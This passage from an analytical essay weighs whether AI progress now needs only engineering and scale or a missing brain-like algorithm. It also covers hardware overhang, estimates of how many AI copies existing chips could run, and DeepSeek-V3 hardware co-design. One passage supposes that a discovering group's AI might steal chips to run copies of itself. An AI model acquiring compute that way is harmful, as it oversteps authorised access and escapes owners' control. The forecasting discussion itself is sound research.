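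Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has stayed closer to the weak form. In December 2025 Business Insider quoted him saying that scaled-up current systems "could be the entirety of the AGI system", though he suspected that one or two breakthroughs would also be necessary. He repeated this a month later to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, naming continual learning, memory and long-term planning, and put AGI five to ten years away. In April, according to a transcript on Versolexis, he said that the returns to scaling were still substantial but smaller than at the start, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage. By October he had shortened his forecast to two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). If he still thinks one or two breakthroughs are missing,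 he must expect them within about that time.

All three men see unpublished results that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they also raise money on the strength of such forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no stake in it.

### Sutton's essay and the record of scaling laws

The usual historical argument for the view comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years, general methods that use a lot of computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs that contained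 knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton thinks the pattern arises because researchers keep adding built-in knowledge, which helps immediately, while computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. The price drops substantially over a period only slightly longer than a research project, so methods that can use more computation eventually outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge. He names two kinds of methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

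This supports betting on compute, but it does not show that the right algorithm already exists. Sutton compares general methods with hand-built ones, not old general methods with new ones, and his examples include changes of general method. Go programs needed learning from self-play as well as search, and speech recognition moved from hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, to deep learning. Patel pointed out to Amodei that Sutton is sceptical of language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the core of human learning would not need purpose-built training exercises to learn to use Excel.

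Scaling laws are more direct evidence, because they hold the method roughly fixed and vary the compute. Besides the language-model results of Kaplan and colleagues, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, cite earlier work on images, text and audio. That work found that error falls as a power of compute, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the compute cuts the error by between 15% and 55%. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin stress that the pattern recurs across many tasks and network designs. Developers rely on it to choose a design from small experiments before they pay for a large run.

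In February 2025 Altman turned the pattern into a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it (quoted in MacKenzie 2026, *AI's Scale*). The rule implies that intelligence rises by the same amount each time resources grow tenfold. MacKenzie, a sociologist, draws attention to these diminishing returns. If training compute quadruples every year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so exponential growth in compute produces linear progress. This source of progress stops once compute stops growing.

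This record has two weak points. First, the laws describe loss on a particular body of text. Beren Millidge, who trains such models, writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that clear laws exist only for model size, amount of data and loss, and only when the kind of data stays the same. The industry has gone on to "scale" data quality, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning, and he thinks the classic kind of scaling has played a relatively small part in recent progress. Second, the fits are fragile. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models.

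### What the engineering consists of

Millidge's account also best describes what engineering means here. He lists five requirements for scaling: an objective that keeps rewarding better models, data with enough learnable complexity, a network that stays numerically stable as it grows, a training procedure that keeps reducing the error, and the infrastructure to do this at large scale. He considers most of the research on the first four done, which often leaves infrastructure as the largest challenge.

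Infrastructure includes the chips, memory and interconnect that limit how fast a calculation can run, the kernels that determine how close a program gets to that limit, and the electricity supply. MacKenzie gives the example of a gas-fired plant being built at Homer City, Pennsylvania, partly to meet demand from datacentres. It will generate 4.4 gigawatts, more than Scotland's peak winter demand.

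Fault tolerance becomes important because the chips in a training run normally work in step, so one failure can stop them all. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a run on 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes. Engineers save the state of the model at intervals so they can restart from the last copy, and saving and restarting must be fast enough that the run still spends most of its time training.

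Some faults appear only at scale. Millidge describes errors that leak information to a network about the tokens it is supposed to predict. In one mixture-of-experts design, each expert selects its tokens from the whole text, so whether it selects an early token depends partly on later ones. A small model trains normally because it lacks the capacity to exploit the leak, but a large one learns to exploit it, and the training run can collapse for no obvious reason. Finding such a fault takes skill and patience, but nobody doubts that a fix exists, so this work is engineering in the sense of the weak form.

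Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, based on the company plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. These four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), although that figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

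Spending on this scale shows that companies expect more compute to pay off. It is weaker evidence that they expect compute to be enough, since they would also want the machines if they expected a new algorithm. Amodei is more cautious in his purchases than in his forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was spending less aggressively than its largest rivals because, according to Amodei, even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

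### Sutskever on the return to research

Ilya Sutskever helped start the race for scale. He was one of three people who created the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and he co-founded OpenAI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company betting on a different approach. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research, "just with big computers".

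He gives three reasons. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, will run out of data. Compute is already so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform everything. Models also generalise much worse than people do. A model that has practised every known competitive programming problem may still introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

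Sutskever also explains why companies would prefer scaling even if research were the better bet. A company that buys more compute and data for a recipe that works can be fairly sure of an improvement, but if it pays researchers to look for a new recipe, they may find nothing. He adds that researchers have needed little compute to prove major ideas. No experiment in the original transformer paper, for example, used more than 64 GPUs. Patel replies that the transformer won general acceptance only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agrees. So researchers may be able to find an idea with a small experiment, but they need many more machines to convince the field that it is the right one.

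AI capabilities have risen steeply since that interview. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent did so for 2.5% of projects (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% a year later. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) describes internal OpenAI experiments that proved hard mathematical results such as Navier–Stokes. Anyone who took the end of the age of scaling to mean a general slowdown was wrong. Sutskever's own claim is harder to judge, because developers changed their training methods and data over the same period, as he said they would have to.

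### Hooker on small models that beat large ones

Hooker also argues, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises her main examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models and found that such cases were part of a systematic trend.

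These comparisons are based on model size, which is not the same as compute. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that developers who expect heavy use of a model now train a smaller one on far more text than would be best for training alone, since a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, that is 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Epoch AI also mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, so part of its ability comes from compute used on the larger model.

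Even so, Llama-3 8B performed better with a fifth of the compute, so improved methods and data must account for the rest. Millidge attributes much of this kind of progress to data. Developers now select text that resembles the tasks they want models to do well or, he adds cynically, the tests they expect models to face. Models can then learn those tasks without first learning as much unrelated material, such as celebrity gossip.

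None of this shows that scale has stopped helping. Hooker's examples compare new methods with old ones, so they don't show what happens when a developer uses the new method on a larger model. Scaling-law experiments keep the training method fixed and vary the compute, and in them larger runs still reach a lower loss. Her stronger point is that scaling laws reliably predict only that loss, not the abilities a larger run will bring.

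Diminishing returns may also narrow the gap between developers. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model a world in which each additional unit of compute adds much less capability than the last, and conclude that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the leaders. That could happen even if larger models always remained somewhat better.

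### Whether reasoning models were engineering

What counts as "only engineering" depends on how one classifies reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. After pre-training, these models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model works through a problem in perhaps thousands of written steps and a program grades its answer. Training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

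Amodei regards this stage as a continuation of what came before. Reinforcement learning had already worked at large scale in AlphaGo and in OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, and his 2017 list allowed for it. He reports that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time. But Patel and Millidge both note that no public scaling law for this stage is widely accepted.

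The opposing argument is that compute alone would not have led anyone from pre-training to o1. Someone had to discover that grading a language model's answers could teach it to reason, and Sutskever observes that o1 arguably did not use especially large amounts of compute. It seems fairest to count the discovery as research and the expansion that followed as engineering. A forecaster who said in 2022 that pre-training was the only algorithm developers needed would have been wrong, but one who held the weak form of the view would have done well, since developers found the missing method within about two years.

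The distinction is easy to blur. Amodei's list requires an objective that can scale but does not specify which, and any future method that succeeds will presumably have one. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". Sutskever said that if someone found a whole new way to train models, it would be ambiguous whether to call it scaling. If every new method counts as engineering once it works, the claim that only engineering remains is true but useless for forecasting, because it would also have been true in the 1980s, when researchers already had backpropagation and convolutional networks.

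The view that only engineering remains becomes substantive again if its defenders specify the recipe in advance. For example, they could say that transformers, including mixtures of experts, trained by next-token prediction and then by reinforcement learning on graded tasks, are sufficient as of December 2026. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), by contrast, lists scaling and technological paradigm shifts as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence.

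### What would count against it

For a fixed recipe, the clearest evidence against this view would be that the loss or the reinforcement-learning scores stop improving as developers add compute and suitable data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that the claim about loss is easy to falsify this way. They consider the more interesting claim, that new abilities emerge as loss falls, unfalsifiable as it stands, because its defenders don't say which abilities will appear or when. A defender of the strong form of the view could answer them by naming the tasks and the amount of compute before the run.

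Tasks that are hard to grade would be the best test of the strong form, because part of Amodei's doubt concerns them. The strong form would be much less plausible if another hundredfold increase in compute, which would take a little over three years at fourfold annual growth, brought large gains in mathematics and code but almost none in planning or original science. It would fail if human-level work required a model that keeps learning after training and no extension of present methods could provide such learning. Amodei thinks this learning may not be required, because models already adapt well to what they read within a long prompt.

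The weak form is harder to refute, since a defender can always ask for more time. Continual learning is a fair test. Hassabis said in January 2026 that nobody had solved it, and several rich laboratories have strong reasons to try. If they still hadn't solved it after five years of serious effort, it would be hard to maintain that the remaining research is the kind that reliably succeeds with enough money. In the meantime, outsiders will have trouble judging the strong form, because companies usually change the recipe and the compute together and publish few details of either.

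## The view that the hardware already exists and an algorithm is missing

Long before large language models, some forecasters argued that computers would soon be powerful enough for human-level AI, and that the difficulty was knowing what program to run on them. Steven Byrnes, a researcher of brain-like AI, makes the most detailed recent case for this view. He thinks the missing program resembles the way the human brain learns and would run on a gaming computer.

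### The argument from 2010 to 2014

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. They predicted that processors more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within several decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades. Critics disputed the second prediction because people could have fast hardware without knowing what software to run on it. The paper considers what would happen if the critics were right.

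Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their conference talk, argues that the effects of human-level AI depend on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest machine its makers can afford, with little left over for copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving past the point where it could run such an AI, so when the software arrives, its makers can immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version. Pessimists about software should therefore expect human-level AI to come late and have sudden effects.

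Sandberg thought software was probably the bottleneck. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress depended on rare insights that had to come in sequence, so 10,000 people probably couldn't make more progress in one year than 1,000 could in ten. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers of the time also suspected software was the bottleneck, and that by the time they had designed it, the hardware might run it at far above human speed.

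The argument assumes that people write the software themselves. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Faster hardware then helps solve the software problem. Language models don't fit either of Sandberg's cases well, because developers train the largest ones near the limit of what they can afford but can run many copies afterwards.

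In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expected an AI to make large gains by using its existing computing power better or renting more, without waiting for faster computers or new chip factories. His evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', so the gain in intelligence cannot have required an exponential increase in hardware. Better neural algorithms could have let brains shrink and do the same work with less energy, but brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers that the better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. If the same is true of AI, a better algorithm is more useful to someone with a lot of hardware, as with scale-dependent improvements. He concedes that the evolutionary record gives almost no numbers for this.

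In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) observed that a small project could easily get more computing power by spending a thousand times more or waiting a few years for prices to fall. But he described an exception, in which the first human-level system comes from a large project on expensive supercomputers that nobody can cheaply scale up. Today's leading developers look much more like the exception, because companies that together plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in a year cannot spend a thousand times more. One participant in the reading group *Superintelligence 6* thought at the time that the hardware overhang had probably already been used up. For a large developer, most of any remaining overhang has to come from a better algorithm or from the gap between training and running costs.

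Bostrom also thought the last critical idea might come from one person or a small group, provided the system was simple and depended on getting a few basic principles right. Byrnes believes the system is simple in this way.

### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and is built from about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the repeating units work. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory could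 be turned into a program that does everything the cortex does.

He expects human-level AI of this kind to need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to run at human speed and to train from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the reference point, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He also thinks that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. He guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

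Byrnes expects the gap to be short because he thinks the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human text, which already contains a great deal of knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing itself. He argues that reaching human understanding this way is most of the difficulty, and that a system that did so could go well beyond it with a little more work and training time. Before reaching that level, it would look worse than a language model at nearly everything, so few people would pay attention to it.

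One objection is that if such a valuable algorithm existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, though he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a long record of failure doesn't show that no solution exists, and that a solution can take a lot of work to discover even if it looks simple in hindsight.

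The cortex shows that some learning algorithm reaches human-level intelligence without a datacentre's worth of text. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or that people can find it soon. One commenter on the post says that the brain seems much more complex than a language model, and that modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could convey their core.

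### How much computation a brain does

Byrnes's hardware claim depends on how much computation it takes to match a brain. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the usual reference. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- Estimate the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does.
- Take a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up its cost to the whole brain.
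- Use the brain's energy budget and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information to set an upper bound.
- Use the rate at which the brain moves information as a guide to how much it computes.

Carlsmith relies mostly on the first method, which suggests that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. These are estimates of what would be sufficient, and the minimum could be lower because a program need not work the way the brain does.

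The Rubin GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in BF16. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain is therefore equivalent to a quarter of one chip, and his plausible range runs from a four-hundredth of a chip to 25 chips. If a brain requires 10²¹ operations a second, matching it would take 250,000 chips. Most of this range supports the view that enough hardware exists, but whether each copy needs one chip or a whole datacentre would greatly affect what happens after the algorithm is discovered.

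The estimates also allow a rough check of Byrnes's figure for training. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 10²⁴ by the age of 30. That is 20 times less than GPT-4's training compute and 50 times more than Byrnes expects. For his figure of 2 × 10²² to be right, the brain would have to do only about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, or the program would have to learn from less experience than a person does. His figure is possible but optimistic. He expects to remove some human inefficiencies, and his estimate rests on his own views about which computations the brain performs.

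Carlsmith's numbers also assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, though he warns that these are often the bottleneck in brain modelling. A brain stores its long-term memories in the same place where it computes, whereas a GPU has to fetch every parameter from memory. If the missing algorithm also relies on storing memories where it computes, existing chips could run it more slowly than their peak speeds suggest. Byrnes thinks developers would make the algorithm efficient early on, while it still seemed irrelevant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run.

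### How many copies could run

Hardware overhang in the default sense is about the number of copies, and for a language model this is easy to estimate. Training takes 6ND operations and generating a token takes 2N, so the compute for one training run could instead generate 3D tokens. If the run lasts T seconds and each copy writes r tokens a second,

number of copies = 3D / (T × r)

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. With 15 trillion training tokens, a 90-day run and 10 tokens a second for each copy, the chips could run about 580,000 copies. Twice as many chips would finish the same training run in half the time and could then run twice as many copies.

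The formula counts only arithmetic. A working copy also needs memory, because the chips store intermediate results for every token it has read or written. For LLaMA 3-70B in BF16, these results take up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 33 gigabytes for 100,000.

Training this model in 90 days would take about 4,400 TPU v5p chips at 40% of their peak speed. Each has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 2.8 terabytes a second. If every group of eight chips holds one set of the model's parameters, the rest of the memory is free for copies, with these results:

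| What limits the number | Copies at 10 tokens a second | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 580,000 | 116,000 |
| Memory, with 8,000 tokens of text per copy | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| Memory, with 100,000 tokens of text per copy | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Memory capacity is the limit at 10 tokens a second, and bandwidth is the limit at 50, because a chip can read its full memory only 29 times a second and has to leave part of it empty to go faster. Storing everything in eight bits would roughly double the figures in the lower two rows, while traffic between chips would reduce them. An AI that does a skilled person's job probably needs to keep a lot of text in context, so for this model the bottom row is likely closer to the truth than the top one, though ten thousand tireless researchers would still be a large addition to any company.

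devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, arrived at 1.2 million copies. The calculation takes the 24,000 H100 GPUs in a cluster that Meta used for LLaMA 3-70B, assumes 2,000 tokens a second from each, and gives every copy 40 tokens a second. The result is higher mainly because the cluster is so large for the job. At 40% of peak speed it could train the model in about eight days. It also puts 50 copies on each GPU, which leaves each copy room for fewer than 4,000 tokens of text in BF16. With 100,000 tokens each, the cluster would hold about 45,000 copies.

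devrandom acknowledges that a new kind of AI might need smaller training clusters and so reduce the overhang. Byrnes's proposal would do exactly that. He expects researchers to train a brain-like system to adult level in a couple of weeks on perhaps ten H100s. Squeezing 20 years of experience into two weeks means running at about 500 times human speed, so the same chips could run at most a few hundred copies at normal speed, assuming that learning costs about as much as running. The large numbers come from everyone else's chips. Byrnes expects there to be enough in the world for hundreds of millions of human-level systems, and Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* also speaks of hundreds of millions of AGIs.

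A small group that made the discovery would not own those chips, so it would have to buy or rent them, or its AI would have to steal them. Renting might not take long if one chip could do a professional's work, since the group could then outbid most other users. But a sudden rise in rental prices would give the rest of the world some notice.

### Whether "enough hardware" means anything

Moravec calculated in 1988 that a computer would need about 100 trillion operations a second to equal the brain. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached that level in 2008, earlier than Moravec had predicted, but no human-level AI appeared. By Moravec's standard, the world has had enough hardware for 18 years. Knowing in 2008 that the hardware was sufficient would have helped a forecaster very little in predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

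In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman objects that a claim that hardware is sufficient must specify how good the algorithm is. Otherwise, the claim was probably true long ago and predicts nothing. Yudkowsky similarly says that there is no constant threshold, because every better algorithm changes what a given machine can do.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defends the idea by restating it as a claim about how likely researchers are to be one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs use. The commenter admits that this is fuzzy, because even someone who knew every possible design for an AGI would be unsure how long people would take to find the right insights.

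The reply succeeds, but it shifts the burden of proof. Brain-compute estimates can show that existing hardware could run an efficient algorithm, but not whether anyone will find one next year or in 2060. Byrnes's version is specific enough to pass Stein-Perlman's test, because he names a type of algorithm, a compute budget and a range of dates. The dates have the least support, and Byrnes himself says that nobody knows when the new kind of AI will arrive.

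### Whether a crude version would come first

The commenter who compared brains with language models raises a more damaging objection in reply to Byrnes. Before anyone has the complete brain-like algorithm, someone will have a worse version, and large clusters can make up for some of its faults. The commenter expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also make the worse version useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation.

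Byrnes's own numbers strengthen this objection. If the finished algorithm needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, a version a thousand times less efficient needs 2 × 10²⁵, about the amount used to train GPT-4. Several companies can now easily afford that. So the more spare hardware there is, the earlier an inefficient version of the algorithm should start to work, and the less sudden the arrival of the efficient version will be.

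In reply to a related argument, Byrnes says that anyone who expects smooth progress has to name something that slows it down, and that he can't see what it would be. The commenter suggests the need to improve efficiency, since going from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient would take a lot of ordinary research. As a rough comparison for the next stage, the commenter uses AlphaZero's results in Go to estimate that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

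A sudden jump therefore requires that the crude version either fail completely at every scale or never get a large test. The second is quite possible. Byrnes expects the new approach to struggle for money and attention until it can do things that language models can't, and companies have little reason to give a large cluster to a method that performs worse than their own product in small experiments. But this depends on companies overlooking the method, and they are looking for new methods harder than ever.

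### What language models do to the argument

If language models reach human-level AI before anyone finds the missing algorithm, that algorithm was not necessary, though a more efficient one might still exist. Byrnes believes they won't, and that no amount of additional data, reinforcement learning or supporting software will take them to superintelligence. He does not argue for this in the post, admits that he could be wrong, and expects to find out fairly soon. He counts an AI as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help.

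Byrnes argues that language models are limited because they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes existing human knowledge a natural ceiling. This has become harder to defend since he wrote it. Cheeky Pint reported in 2026 that internal OpenAI experiments had produced proofs of hard mathematical results such as Navier–Stokes, for which there was no human proof to imitate. A defender could reply that reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation in mathematics because a program can check a proof, whereas founding a company gives no such quick and reliable grade. That reply preserves Byrnes's position for such tasks, which are also the ones Amodei is least sure about, but the remaining claim is much narrower than a general ceiling at human knowledge.

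In July 2026, Byrnes added a note about another lesson people draw from language models, which is that algorithms improve through a long series of small gains. He considers this somewhat misleading even for language models. To the extent that it's true, he thinks it's because language models rely on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system would not.

Language models might also find the missing algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts it, since he expects them to remain research tools comparable to a programming library. He also isn't sure he would care if they did, because the world after the discovery worries him more than the world before it. But the size of the overhang depends a good deal on who makes the discovery. A few researchers with ten GPUs would have to acquire hardware before they could run many copies, while a company whose AI agents found the algorithm would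 already have the datacentres and could switch them to the new program as soon as it worked.

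## The view that algorithms and hardware adapt to each other

A fourth view is that large gaps between algorithms and hardware seldom form, because people close them while they are still small. Researchers rework a promising idea until it runs well on the chips they have, and chip makers add what successful models need. Researchers also usually reach a new capability with a worse algorithm and more compute before they find a better algorithm for it. People who hold this view expect many moderate gains, each due partly to software and partly to hardware, and few sudden jumps.

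### Why weaker algorithms should arrive first

Gradualists, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reason that inventions usually work badly before they work well. The objection to Byrnes, that a crude version of a brain-like algorithm would work first on a large cluster, is an example of this reasoning. The finished version would then only reduce the computing power needed for a capability that already existed.

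On this argument, the size of a jump depends on the largest single improvement between versions, not on the total. If compute grows by a factor g each year, an improvement by a factor s is worth about

ln s / ln g

years of that growth. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the transformer's estimated gain of 7.2 is worth 1.4 years. A thousandfold gain is worth 4.9 years if it comes all at once, but if it comes as ten doublings spread over a decade, it only makes the trend a little steeper.

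Even if crude versions of an algorithm work and someone tests them at large scale, the argument for gradualism is weaker when the finished algorithm needs most of a datacentre, because nobody could run a version that needs a hundred times as much compute. Gradualism is therefore most plausible when the finished algorithm needs very little compute, which is also the case that most worries people who believe in an overhang.

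Machine translation offers mixed evidence for this view. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google overtook academic groups in 2005 by training a simple statistical model on over a trillion words. Researchers had ignored the growth of computing power for too long, and they used up the unused capacity within about two years. After that, each further gain in quality required doubling the data. By 2013, an academic group with modest hardware and an efficient software library could win the annual contest for translation into English.

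Then neural networks replaced the statistical method. They swept the annual contests within two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Saphra and colleagues conclude that progress is not continuous. Weaker versions did come first, as a gradualist could answer. One group had put a small neural network into a translation system in 2006, and the basic design of the later systems dates from 1997. But nobody used more compute to reach the new level of quality early, because most of the field ignored this public work for a decade and almost nobody tried to scale it up.

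### Millidge's answer to the hardware lottery

In a direct answer to Hooker, Beren Millidge applies the idea of adaptation to intelligence in general. He thinks brains and deep learning systems work on the same principles: a large, flexible network learns to predict its input from a lot of data. In his view, they look different because each applies those principles in a way that suits its hardware.

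A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so its connections are sparse and its neurons fire slowly. It receives experiences one at a time and cannot train on shuffled batches of them. Its sheet of neurons can easily multiply a vector by a matrix but not two matrices together, so it processes sequences step by step. A GPU can use 700 watts or more and multiplies large dense matrices very quickly, but it has little memory close to its arithmetic units. Millidge estimates that an H100 performs as many operations per second as a brain. However, the H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, while the brain has, by his estimate, 1 to 10 trillion synapses that can all be active at once. Deep learning therefore uses dense matrices even when the pattern to be learned is sparse, and it stacks many layers where a brain would refine its answer over repeated passes.

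On this view, hardware determines what form good algorithms take more than whether they win. Millidge agrees with Hooker that hardware has to fit the algorithm closely enough, which CPUs did not. But Hooker suspects that the field missed better ideas, whereas Millidge expects most successful alternatives to be other versions of the same principles.

Millidge also disagrees with Byrnes. If the brain's efficiency comes largely from its hardware, no program can fully reproduce it on a gaming GPU. He makes one exception, since he thinks learning from a continuous stream of experience may require algorithms that deep learning lacks.

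Millidge's main evidence is that artificial networks and brains often come to represent things in similar ways. This is suggestive, but it comes from only two kinds of system, one loosely modelled on the other, and he says he overstates the argument for effect. Shared principles also don't imply equal efficiency. Millidge thinks that fitting dense networks to sparse problems makes GPUs significantly less efficient, and that chips built more like brains are a largely unexplored alternative. His argument is therefore compatible with a large hardware mismatch, even if no important principle is missing.

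### How DeepSeek fitted a model to its chips

The best-documented case of adaptation is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how its developers used co-design, choosing the model and the hardware to suit each other's limits. They trained it on 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a variant of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules, and it exchanges data with other GPUs in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100.

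**Mixture of experts.** In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through a large dense network in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, the experts. A router scores them for each token, and only the best-scoring ones run. In DeepSeek-V3, the output for a token with vector x is

E₀(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where E₀ is an expert that processes every token, the sum covers the 8 experts that the router picks out of 256, and gᵢ is the weight it gives each one. The model has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion.

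This design addressed a shortage of arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek's network could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but policy and regulatory constraints kept the number to just over 2,000. Training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day. If each token had required as many operations as Llama's, it would have processed about 28 billion a day at the same efficiency.

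A mixture of experts saves work by skipping parameters, as unstructured sparsity would, but it skips them in blocks large enough for a GPU's matrix units. However, it needs large batches. On average, each of the 256 experts receives one token in 32. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per parameter matrix to reach full speed, so the chips that share the experts need a combined batch of about 9,500 tokens. A training run has batches that large, but a service with few users may not.

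The tokens also have to travel to their experts, and the H800 is weak at moving data between servers. In practice, each chip could send about 160 gigabytes a second within its server and 40 to other servers. The developers spread the experts over eight servers and changed the router so that each token goes to at most four of them. A chip sends one copy of the token to each chosen server, and the faster internal links pass it on. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers. It also restricts which experts the model can combine, and the network is the only reason for that restriction.

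The attention cache holds the intermediate results that a chip stores for every token of text. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, or 516 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. DeepSeek-V3 learns during training to compress these results into a single vector of 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or 70 kilobytes per token.

The limits here were memory capacity and bandwidth, which constrain the H100 just as much. Compression eases both limits. The model's 128 attention heads make their comparisons separately but all use the same stored vector, so a chip can perform about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads, compared with 16 for Llama. The method does extra arithmetic, for which GPUs have ample capacity during generation, to reduce memory traffic.

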